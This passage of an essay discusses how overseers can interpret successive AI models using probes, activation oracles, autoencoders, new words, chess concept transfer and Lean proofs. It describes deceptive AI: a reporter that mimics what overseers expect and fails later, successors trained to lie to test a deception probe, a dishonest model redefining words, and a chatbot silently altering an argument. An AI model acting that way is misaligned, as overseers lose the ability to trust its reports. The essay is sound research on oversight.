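The best linear map from the successor to the predecessor is c = 1 × g + 0 × v, which has zero error but discards the successor's information about live cells. If the predecessor had happened to give dead bacteria 0.6, the best map would be c = 0.6g + 0.4v, which reproduces that value exactly. With either map, the old probe recovers what the predecessor would have represented, which may differ from what the successor believes. An honesty check built on such a map could pass a report that agrees with the predecessor's mistake.

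A probe applied unchanged to a fine-tuned successor has a similar blind spot, because it can't register anything the successor adds perpendicular to w.

Some evidence suggests that successors have content their predecessors lack. Chen and colleagues mapped activations from the larger Gemma-2 model to the smaller one and back, which raised the larger model's prediction error by 13%. The opposite round trip raised the smaller model's error by less than 1%. Some of the 13% may be because the smaller model's activations have fewer dimensions. Du and colleagues copied activations for factual statements between base and fine-tuned models. Copying from the base model to the fine-tuned one almost always worked, but the reverse often failed, so fine-tuning seems to have added new ways of representing facts.

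Refusal comes closest to being a measured case of a concept the predecessor mostly lacked. The old direction failed, but the researchers could fit a new one because they had lists of harmful and harmless requests, whereas nobody has a comparable list for the laboratory's unnamed hazard.

### Testing a concept that the predecessor lacks

An experiment on this problem would need a concept that the researchers know and the predecessor doesn't. They could build one from simulated laboratory records:

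1. Train the predecessor only on tubes in which foreign DNA and live cells occur together. Train several successors on records that also include dead bacteria, some by fine-tuning the predecessor and others from new random weights.
2. Check with true labels that probes can separate live from dead bacteria in the successors but not in the predecessor. An untrained network should serve as a control, since a probe might find the difference in the raw input.
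3. Build a contamination probe and a deception probe on the predecessor. Carry them to each successor unchanged or through a map, without using any labels for live and dead cells.
4. Train some successors to lie about live cells and others to lie about a fact that the predecessor also represents. Test whether the deception probe catches both kinds of lie.

The researchers would have to score the dead bacteria separately, because rare cases barely affect an overall score. They should also give a check credit for flagging that it doesn't apply, which may be the best an old check can do.

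If the deception probe caught lies about live cells as reliably as the other lies, that would be strong evidence for a signal of lying that doesn't depend on the concept involved. If it caught only lies about the shared fact, developers would have reason to distrust a clean result wherever a successor knows more than its predecessor. The experiment would still be easier than the real problem, because the researchers would know which concept to look for.

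## Using each generation to interpret the next

A probe or an activation map preserves one piece of the old model. The laboratory could instead keep the whole predecessor running and use it as a translator. The staff have spent a year checking its answers, so they have some reason to trust it. It would describe the successor's activations in words the staff already use. Once the staff trusted the successor, it would do the same for the next model, so each translation would have to cover only one generation of change.

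### The case for small steps

A person who looks at a model's activations sees thousands of numbers. Another model can take those numbers as input and work through millions of examples. The predecessor probably also shares some concepts with the successor that the staff lack.

The steps between generations are small in some cases. A fine-tuned successor starts from its predecessor's weights, and probes trained on the predecessor often work on the successor with little loss of accuracy. But if a developer trains the successor from scratch, being only one generation apart doesn't limit how far its concepts can differ from its predecessor's.

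The old model can help staff interpret the new one even if it lacks the new model's concepts. Suppose the staff ask both models to predict what a culture plate will show. For a tube of dead bacteria, the old model predicts growth and the new one predicts an empty plate. The staff can use the disagreement to decide which tubes to look at, though it doesn't explain what the new model has learned.

### Where the predecessor can mislead

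The predecessor may also lack the concept. This is likely in exactly the cases where people need a translator, because a concept that both models have isn't part of the shift. A predecessor trained on biology textbooks might still describe dead bacteria as "foreign DNA, no live cells", but it may have no such phrase for the hazard that nobody has named.

The two models may also share errors, since they usually learn from similar text. Suppose each model is wrong about 5% of samples. If the errors are independent, both are wrong about the same sample 0.25% of the time. If half of their errors are shared, the figure is at least 2.5%, ten times as high. The staff could easily mistake this agreement for independent confirmation.

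The most serious objection is that a reporter trained on labels the predecessor wrote can score perfectly by working out what the predecessor would conclude, as a human simulator does with people. Christiano and colleagues describe a general version of this problem, in which honest AI assistants have taught people as much as possible. A bad reporter can then answer with whatever follows from the best model of the world that people and their assistants reached, and nobody would notice anything wrong during training. The reporter fails later, when the vault's AI exploits something missing from that model, such as a fact about transistors that lets it corrupt a computer's memory under conditions that look innocent.

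This objection depends partly on a limit on computation, because Christiano and colleagues want a method that needs only slightly more than training the AI without it. A laboratory that could wait for fuller explanations might get further.

### Imitative generalization

Imitative generalization tries to avoid the cost of explanation by searching for a better understanding directly. As Christiano and colleagues outline it, the procedure has three steps:

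1. Consider the possible changes to people's model of the world, such as new variables or new rules.
2. Train a model to predict what forecasts a person with AI assistants would make after adopting any given change.
3. Search for the change that leads to the best forecasts.

People then adopt the winning change and use it to label what happened in each case.

In the laboratory, suppose a technician predicts each culture result from the genetic test and a record of how the sample was treated. The technician believes the genetic test and the culture always agree, and gets 196 of the 200 archived samples right. A note explaining that disinfectant kills bacteria but leaves their DNA behind raises the score to 200, so the search ranks it higher. The note keeps the old meanings of "bacteria" and "DNA", and the technician can now correctly describe the four samples where the tests disagree. The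 predecessor could help with the second step because it already predicts technicians well.

This method can fail because the search rewards only accurate forecasts. The change that forecasts best might be a rule book with ten thousand numbered variables, none of which stands for bacteria, DNA or anything else familiar. A technician who followed it would forecast every plate correctly without knowing which tubes were contaminated.

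Allowing only changes that keep the familiar variables would exclude the rule book, but it may also exclude the best forecasts. In that case the successor, which developers trained without the restriction, would have information that the staff's improved model leaves out, and the bad reporter from the previous objection would work again.

Christiano and colleagues thought there was still a way forward. People who have the rule book can study how it works, which may be much easier than discovering it. They compare this to aliens handing us the code of a simulation that we live in, along with a way to render it as video. Working out the rules from inside might take tens of thousands of years, but matching parts of the code to familiar things might take only a few, and the right match might be obvious once somebody found it. But they couldn't describe a general way for people to recognise the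 right match in a model. Without one, people can only label the cases they understand, and a human simulator would fit those labels too.

### Training models to describe activations

Researchers have since built something close to the proposed translator. LatentQA, a method from Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, gives a target model a "control prompt" that makes it represent something known, such as a persona. The method then records the model's activations and trains a second model to answer questions about them in words. An existing commercial language model writes the control prompts and the question-and-answer pairs, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). The training answers therefore use only terms that an older model could already supply.

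Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened the training. They kept the LatentQA questions and added seven sets of yes/no questions, such as whether a film review is positive. They also trained the oracle to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the text that produced the activations. To pass an activation v to the oracle, they add it to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder word:

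new h = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of the list of numbers. This adds the direction of v at the same strength as h, however large v was.

The researchers trained each oracle on an original model and then used it, unchanged, on fine-tuned versions of that model, much as a predecessor would be used to interpret its successor. In one test, the fine-tuned models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. On three of four auditing tasks, the oracles matched or beat the best alternative of any kind. They did less well on models fine-tuned on biographies of invented people. Given activations from a sentence containing only a person's name, they identified facts such as a favourite food about 14% of the time in the open models and 35% in Claude Haiku 3.5. The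 oracles also guess when they are unsure, because their training doesn't teach them to express doubt.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* suggests that a reader trained on the original model can work better than one trained on the successor itself. Its experiments also used secret words, but with other models and prompts. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the word 94% of the time. The rate fell to 71% for oracles trained on a successor that was hiding a different word, and to 35% for oracles trained on the successor they had to read. The word was still detectable inside these last oracles, which had learned not to output it. A likely reason is that the word left a trace in every training example while the correct answers hardly ever mentioned it. The gaps were much smaller for successors trained to refuse questions about the word. Still, this is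 the best evidence I know of for using the predecessor as the reader, at least after fine-tuning and for familiar words such as "leaf" and "moon".

Other results support the worry that the translator reports its own conclusions. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025), a Llama model trained on LatentQA data to read its own activations answered 64% of a set of factual questions correctly. The ordinary Llama model also scored 64% when given only the original text, so the test didn't show that reading activations added anything. In tests where the reader and the target had different knowledge, the reader often answered from its own. Reading across model families mostly failed, which is discouraging for successors trained from scratch. A Ministral model trained to read Llama's activations was right 0–20% of the time, depending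 on the type of question, compared with 41–84% for Llama reading its own.

### Better labels, and no labels

Part of the trouble may be the labels. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that many LatentQA questions ask for details that are hard to recover from activations, which teaches the oracle to guess or stay vague. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part that the activations from the first part might answer. Changing only the labels raised the score on their benchmark, where 0 is chance, from 0.244 to 0.310, and adding their other improvements raised it to 0.435.

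The oracles still invented details, so Bauer and colleagues also tried sampling ten answers per item and keeping an item only when at least 80% of its answers agreed. On the secret-word task this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but it kept only 19.4% of the items. For a concept with no familiar name, the filter might remove the answer, or the ten samples might agree on the nearest old word. Oracles' answers can also be too vague to check. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which this was true of about half of the free-text answers.

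A more basic limit is that someone must know the right answer to write a label. If every training answer about a tube is "contaminated" or "clean", the oracle will give one of those answers for a tube of dead bacteria. Some newer recipes rely less on written answers. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), 62.5% of the training examples have the oracle predict text, including the model's next reasoning step. These examples need no labels, but they still reward the oracle for producing text that people or models have already written.

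Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the questions from the main stage of training. One model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for small errors, so a description scores well if it carries information about the activation, whether or not anyone knew what to look for. They measure success as

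variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

The systems scored 0.6–0.8 on three Claude models. Translating the descriptions into French barely lowered the score, so the information seems to be in the descriptions' ordinary meaning and not in a private code.

However, the method still depends on an earlier model, because the descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6 began as guesses by Claude Opus 4.5. Some runs produced garbled text without a preliminary stage, so the researchers asked Opus 4.5 to read passages and list what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one, then trained both parts on its answers. This stage alone explained 0.3–0.4 of the variance, and the style of the answers persisted throughout training.

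Later training improved on those guesses, and the resulting descriptions were useful. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data. But the descriptions also contain false details, such as the name of a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. The 20–40% of variance they leave unexplained could include concepts that are hard to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this possibility, giving the example of a hidden trigger that a model may be unable to describe.

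An existing vocabulary can still express some new concepts, because a phrase can describe something that has no single name. The vocabulary's limits matter most in a messy mismatch, where no phrase of reasonable length would describe the new concept.

### Recording concepts as they form

A translator that sees only the finished successor has to guess what each part of the network means. Developers could also interpret the model while it trains and note when each concept first appears. This idea draws on the causal theory of reference, according to which "Neptune" names a particular planet partly because astronomers gave it that name in 1846. A record of when a group of neurons began to respond to mould, and which training texts caused the change, gives evidence about the neurons' meaning that may be missing from the finished network.

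In one version of the proposal, developers train a reader to imitate interpretability experts. For each part of the network, the reader receives the current weights and activations, earlier versions with their interpretations, and the data the model has just seen or will see next. Developers could also arrange the data in a helpful order. If they know the next batch is about culture plates, for example, they know which new concepts to look for. A crosscoder could help compare neighbouring checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

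If a model has 100,000 features and developers examine it at 50 checkpoints, they need five million interpretations. Few teams could produce these by hand, and an automated reader trained on experts' judgements will copy the experts' systematic mistakes. Ordering the training data to help the reader might also make the model worse. When developers train the next model from new random weights, they have to start the record again.

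The main worry is that the proposal assumes no single change in the model's concepts will be so complete that the reader can't connect the old ones to the new. Saving more checkpoints helps if a change is merely fast, but it helps less if many concepts reorganise together, as in the scientific revolutions Kuhn described, because there may be no stage at which most of the old interpretations still hold.

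A continuous record can also mislead, because a label that follows a slowly changing feature can change its meaning without anyone deciding that it should, as in Armstrong's chains of translations. The neuron that first represented the letters "iy" and ended up representing "do it yourself" shows that a feature's origin can have little to do with what it later represents. The record is more useful for detecting such drift than for settling what the label should mean.

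### How errors add up

A chain of translations also accumulates error, and we can put an upper limit on how much. Let C₀ be the first generation's answer to a yes/no question, such as whether a sample is contaminated, and let C₁, C₂ and so on up to Cₙ be the closest counterparts in later generations. Write H(C₀ | C₁) for the average uncertainty, in bits, that remains about C₀ once we know C₁. Then

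H(C₀ | Cₙ) ≤ H(C₀ | C₁) + H(C₁ | C₂) + … + H(Cₙ₋₁ | Cₙ)

We can see why by working backwards from Cₙ. If we know Cₙ, our uncertainty about Cₙ₋₁ is H(Cₙ₋₁ | Cₙ) bits. Cₙ₋₂ then adds at most H(Cₙ₋₂ | Cₙ₋₁) bits, because knowing Cₙ as well as Cₙ₋₁ can't increase our average uncertainty about it. Continuing back to C₀ shows that our uncertainty about the whole list is at most the sum on the right, and we can't be more uncertain about C₀ than about a list that includes it. The same limit applies if we know the last model's full state, because we can compute Cₙ from it.

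For a yes/no question, a best guess that is wrong with probability p leaves at least 2p bits of uncertainty. The error rate is therefore at most half the uncertainty in bits. As an illustration, suppose each step leaves 0.12 bits, the figure from the example of Carol's coin:

| Steps | Uncertainty at most | Errors at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 bits | 6% |
| 3 | 0.36 bits | 18% |
| 5 | 0.60 bits | 30% |
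| 8 | 0.96 bits | 48% |
| 9 | 1.08 bits | no guarantee |

A yes/no question has at most 1 bit of uncertainty, so after nine steps the limit allows the last model's state to reveal nothing about the original concept.

These are upper limits, not forecasts. An uncertainty of 0.12 bits could also mean that each step is wrong only 1.6% of the time. If those errors were independent and equally likely in both directions, about 7.5% of answers would be wrong after five steps and about 13% after nine. These totals allow for a second mistake turning a wrong yes/no answer back into the right one.

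Smaller steps improve the limit only if the uncertainty per step falls faster than the number of steps grows. Ten steps of 0.012 bits give the same total as one step of 0.12 bits. If each translation loses a little no matter how similar the two models are, adding intermediate models or checkpoints makes the limit worse. Recording a concept at 50 checkpoints would require very accurate readings at each one. The laboratory can avoid some of the accumulated uncertainty by testing each new model on the original labelled samples, but only for the kinds of sample that those labels cover.

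If the concept is a natural latent, the staff don't need a chain, because their concept is recoverable directly from any generation that meets the theorem's conditions. If the first and ninth successors meet the conditions equally well, the limit is 0.12 bits for both, regardless of the models in between. The staff would have to check the conditions for each model, and they would still have to find the concept inside the network. The predecessor could suggest where to look, and the staff could test its suggestion against the observations that reveal the concept, so a mistake in one generation's translation wouldn't carry over to the next.

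## Teaching people new concepts, and asking questions that do not need them

All the translations so far use words the laboratory's staff already know, so they lose whatever those words can't express. The laboratory could instead teach the staff the successor's concept and give it a name. It could also stop asking about contamination and ask only questions whose meaning doesn't depend on either side's concepts.

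### Adding words to the language

Some new words are easy to supply. Once the staff know that dead bacteria spoil the genetic test but not the culture, they can write "DNA only" on the label, and the successor can use the same phrase when it gives every reading of a question. The unnamed hazard is harder to name because the staff don't yet know what it is.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that people and machines need a shared set of new words, or neologisms, for cases like this. They think a useful word is neither too specific nor too general. A word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table would almost never apply, while "thing" applies to everything. Words also combine, so someone who knows "house" can work out "houseboat" and "courthouse". This would be hard if we used a paragraph of description instead of the word "house".

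Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long description could stand in for a missing word, but think it would make communication too cumbersome. They concede that referring to a concept is different from understanding it, and expect new words to succeed mainly for concepts just beyond what people already know. In a messy mismatch, a short name wouldn't reduce what people have to learn before they can use it.

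Their method uses the fact that a language model turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before it does anything else. They add a word w to the vocabulary, put it in prompts such as "Give me a w answer", and train only its embedding, E_w:

choose E_w to minimise the average of L(x, y⁺, y⁻)

Here x is a prompt containing the new word w, y⁺ is an answer that shows the concept, and y⁻ is one that doesn't. The loss L falls as the model becomes more likely to give y⁺ and less likely to give y⁻. The rest of the model is frozen, so its behaviour doesn't change on prompts without w.

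People can train a new word on answers they choose, to teach the model a human concept, or on answers from the model's own behaviour, to learn one of its concepts. In a small test of the second kind, Hewitt and colleagues had Google's Gemma model score its own answers and trained a word on the contrast between its best and worst. Asked for an answer that was "extremely not" the new word, Gemma refused to give a recipe for tiramisu. Gemma had often scored refusals lowest, so the word revealed something about its standards. The effect was modest, with average scores of 3.8 out of 5 for "extremely" and 3.2 for "extremely not".

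The laboratory could try this with the batches that the successor rates most and least likely to harm patients. The new word would capture whatever distinguishes the two groups, which might be the hazard or the supplier. Its embedding would also work only in the model it was trained for. A later model trained from scratch would have to learn the word again from the old examples, and it could distinguish two properties that always occurred together in those examples, as happened with DNA and live cells.

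### The model's own definitions

After training a word, one can ask the model what it means. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, did this with a four-billion-weight version of Gemma. They trained words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery and single-sentence answers, using 2,100 examples for each. They then asked Gemma 12 questions about each word and had a stronger model condense its replies into one instruction. To check the instruction, they put it in the prompt in place of the word and measured whether it changed the answers in the same way as the word did, a method they call plug-in evaluation.

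Each score shows how far a prompt moved Gemma from its ordinary answers toward the training examples, as a percentage of the full distance. For example, Gemma normally wrote 42.9 sentences and the single-sentence examples averaged 1.2, so a score of 98% means about two sentences. A score above 100% means the answers went further than the examples.

| Concept | New word | Gemma's description | Best one-word synonym |
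|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Gemma had never seen a description of any of these words, so it is impressive that its own descriptions worked nearly as well as the words on average. But a description can pass the test and still be wrong. The examples for "wrong answers" were factually incorrect replies, while Gemma's description was an instruction to reply with random words or strings of characters, refuse, and make spelling mistakes. Following that instruction produces bad answers, and the description scored higher than the word itself, but it doesn't capture what the examples had in common. The researchers could notice the difference because they had chosen the concept.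 Staff trying to learn an unfamiliar concept from such a description would have nothing to compare it with.

Gemma listed "lack" among its synonyms for the single-sentence word, with the invented explanation that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". Asking for "a lack answer" still cut Gemma's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and it cut the median reply of another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms because models treat them as equivalent but people wouldn't.

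Models can use an ordinary word in a sense that no reader would suspect, so a report in plain English could mislead the people who rely on it. A second model might confirm the report because it uses the word the same way. The known examples are instructions about style, and nobody has shown that models use words in private senses when they report facts.

The most relevant of these experiments involved a concept with no everyday name. An answer counted as "likely" if Gemini gave it a higher average probability than a reference answer. With a new word for this concept, Gemma produced likely answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. So a new word can convey a concept that people would struggle to describe, as long as they can collect examples of it. However, the models could read the new words but not write them, so the laboratory could ask about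 a hazard by its new name, but the successor couldn't use that name to volunteer a warning.

### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's concepts

After a model is trained to use a new word, people still have to learn what the word covers. The best evidence that they can comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, and taught them to four of the world's strongest players.

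They represented a concept as a direction v in the network's activations. AlphaZero chooses moves by exploring many possible continuations, so for each position they could compare the line it preferred with a line it judged worse. If z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations at step t of the better and worse lines, they looked for the v with the smallest sum of absolute entries such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

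The concept is then something that stays at a higher level in the preferred plan than in the alternative. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. Keeping the entries small favours a concept that uses few of the network's activations.

Most of the directions were useless for teaching, so they filtered them. They first took an earlier training version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the final version on positions showing the concept. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on others. Only 2.4% of the concepts passed this stage. They then tried to rebuild each remaining direction from k directions typical of grandmasters' games and from k directions typical of AlphaZero's games:

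novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

They kept a concept only if its novelty was positive for every k they tried, which removed another 27%. Fewer than 2% of the original concepts passed both filters. The novelty score is a reasonable filter, but it compares games as AlphaZero's network represents them, so it can't show that no player had ever had the idea.

Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts to them. The table shows how often they found AlphaZero's move.

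| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters improved from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle, most players would continue an attack on the enemy king, whereas AlphaZero moves its queen away to regroup on the other side of the board. The grandmasters called some of the ideas new and "not natural".

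Schut and colleagues reasonably present this as a proof of concept. They also trained the student network on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it learned less from those. They made no such comparison for the grandmasters, so some of the grandmasters' gain could come from learning to expect counterintuitive moves, though players at that level already look for them.

The grandmasters also learned without a definition. Schut and colleagues found the concepts hard to label without oversimplifying them, and they admit that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for one concept have in common. This is encouraging for the laboratory, because if technicians could learn from examples to pick out the hazardous batches, "Is this batch one of those?" would be a meaningful question even if nobody could define the group. But two technicians could learn slightly different concepts from the same few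 examples, and would find out only when they disagreed about a new batch.

### Why chess is a favourable case

In chess, the player and the machine have the same board and rules, and anyone can test a plan by playing it out. Centuries of recorded games give a fair picture of what people already know. AlphaZero also has a good deal in common with its students. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from its activations, although it trained on no human games. The students were current or former world champions, ranked in the top 0.004% of international players. A laboratory can't test a batch on patients and then undo the effects, and its technicians may be far from the limit of human knowledge about proteins.

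Teaching by explanation has gone less well. In 1988, the early AI researcher Donald Michie proposed calling a machine's learning "ultra-strong" when it can teach people a hypothesis in a way that measurably improves their performance. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends this as a central aim for AI systems that do science. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) tested this kind of teaching by comparing people who learned a strategy on their own, with explanations from a language model, or with short explanations by experts. It concludes that the model's explanations were not yet good enough to teach the strategy, and that measures of an explanation's quality poorly predicted what people learned from it. Newer models may well do better, but the result is still a good reason to test what technicians can do after a lesson instead of asking whether they found it clear.

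*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that models teach people so they can keep up with concepts that may be superhuman. This would take much less work than extracting each concept by hand. However, a dishonest successor could teach the staff a convenient meaning for a word before answering questions that use it. The staff could guard against this by using the word to forecast something they can check.

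### Questions about outcomes

The laboratory could also ask only for forecasts of results that everyone can observe. "Will colonies appear on this plate by Thursday?" means the same to the staff and to any successor, because everyone can look at the plate. The answers to two such questions, one about the plate and one about the genetic test, tell a technician everything needed to use the sample of dead bacteria. Asking "How many patients who receive this batch will fall ill within a month?" would also reveal the presence of the unnamed hazard, without anyone learning what it is.

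If "colony" seems too dependent on theory, as Feyerabend would have argued, the staff can choose an outcome that is harder to dispute, such as the number on an instrument's display.

A forecast may teach people very little. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* describes a world that has invented machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. A model trained there on a few hundred days of observations could accurately predict the planets' positions without anyone learning the laws of motion. That is acceptable when people only want the positions.

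Asking only about observations is less acceptable when the observations can mislead. An honest successor will correctly forecast a clear plate for the mouldy tube with preservative, just as the vault's predictor correctly forecasts a picture of a diamond after a thief has tampered with the camera. The staff could also ask about other tests, and a genetic test would expose the mould. But asking about more tests protects them only from problems that at least one of those tests would reveal.

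The staff can check a forecast about patients only after they ship the batch. If they heed a warning and destroy the batch, nobody finds out whether the warning was true. A successor could therefore be accurate on every forecast that anyone checks and still be dishonest about the outcomes that matter most.

### Statements that a computer can check

Formal languages avoid both problems. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, with a program that checks every step. Its definitions are fixed in code, so it doesn't matter which concepts an AI system used to find a proof. Once the checker accepts a proof, people have a reason to believe the statement that doesn't depend on the system's honesty or beliefs.

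They still have to confirm that the statement is the one they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ makes this statement false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, but would reject any attempted proof. The checker therefore protects people from false misstatements, but not from true ones that are weaker than the intended statement.

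OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. Xena counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code, and in about 38 of these the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. For example, the paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, comes with a checked proof of one of its corollaries.

Reading the statement can also take a lot of work. The AI company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, and the meaning of its theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. The strongest evidence that the statement is right is that the system proved it, since a mistake in the definitions would probably have made it false.

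*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) measured how often AI systems translate ordinary mathematics into Lean faithfully. On 227 statements from university textbooks, an agent built on GPT-5.2 produced valid Lean 87.2% of the time, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% of its translations as faithful. Human reviewers confirmed that most of this gap came from real errors. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, did far better. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, rejected 54 of their translations, but a closer review found real translation errors in only four. Because the older model was wrong about most of the translations it rejected, this result is a reason for caution about the laboratory's plan to keep its predecessor model as an interpreter.

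A checked proof also doesn't guarantee that the accompanying explanation is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave a chatbot a false argument for a true statement about a cubic polynomial and asked for the same argument in Lean. The chatbot fixed the mistake without saying so and returned a correct proof. The paper also reports similar mismatches between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the written version needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five. The theorem is true, but the Lean code doesn't show that every step of the written argument is correct. Even in mathematics, it is now much easier to check whether a claim is true than whether the explanation for it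 is right.

### Questions that neither kind covers

Lean can prove that an incubator's control program never sets the temperature above 40 degrees, given a formal description of the program. No proof can show whether the thermometer works, because that depends on the physical incubator. Nor can a proof alone settle any statement about a tube. The staff could formally define contamination in terms of variables g and v, but they would still need a way to learn the values of g and v for the tube on the bench.

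Many of the questions overseers care about most can't be settled by formal proof or timely observation. "Is there live mould in this tube?" has a definite answer even when a preservative stops the mould from showing up on the plate. "Does the successor expect any harm that it hasn't mentioned?" is about the successor's beliefs, and the staff can observe only what it writes and does. "Is this batch safe?" covers harms that may take years to appear, and also depends on what people count as harm. The staff can sometimes invent a test that answers the question, such as an assay that the preservative doesn't affect, but until then they have to trust a report.

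Teaching people new words doesn't easily fill this gap. Technicians who learn a word for the hazard can check whether the lesson worked by seeing if patients fall ill from the batches they apply it to, and the grandmasters could compare their moves with AlphaZero's. But if technicians learn a word for hidden mould from the cases that the laboratory's tests happen to reveal, they may only have learned to recognise mould that the tests can detect.
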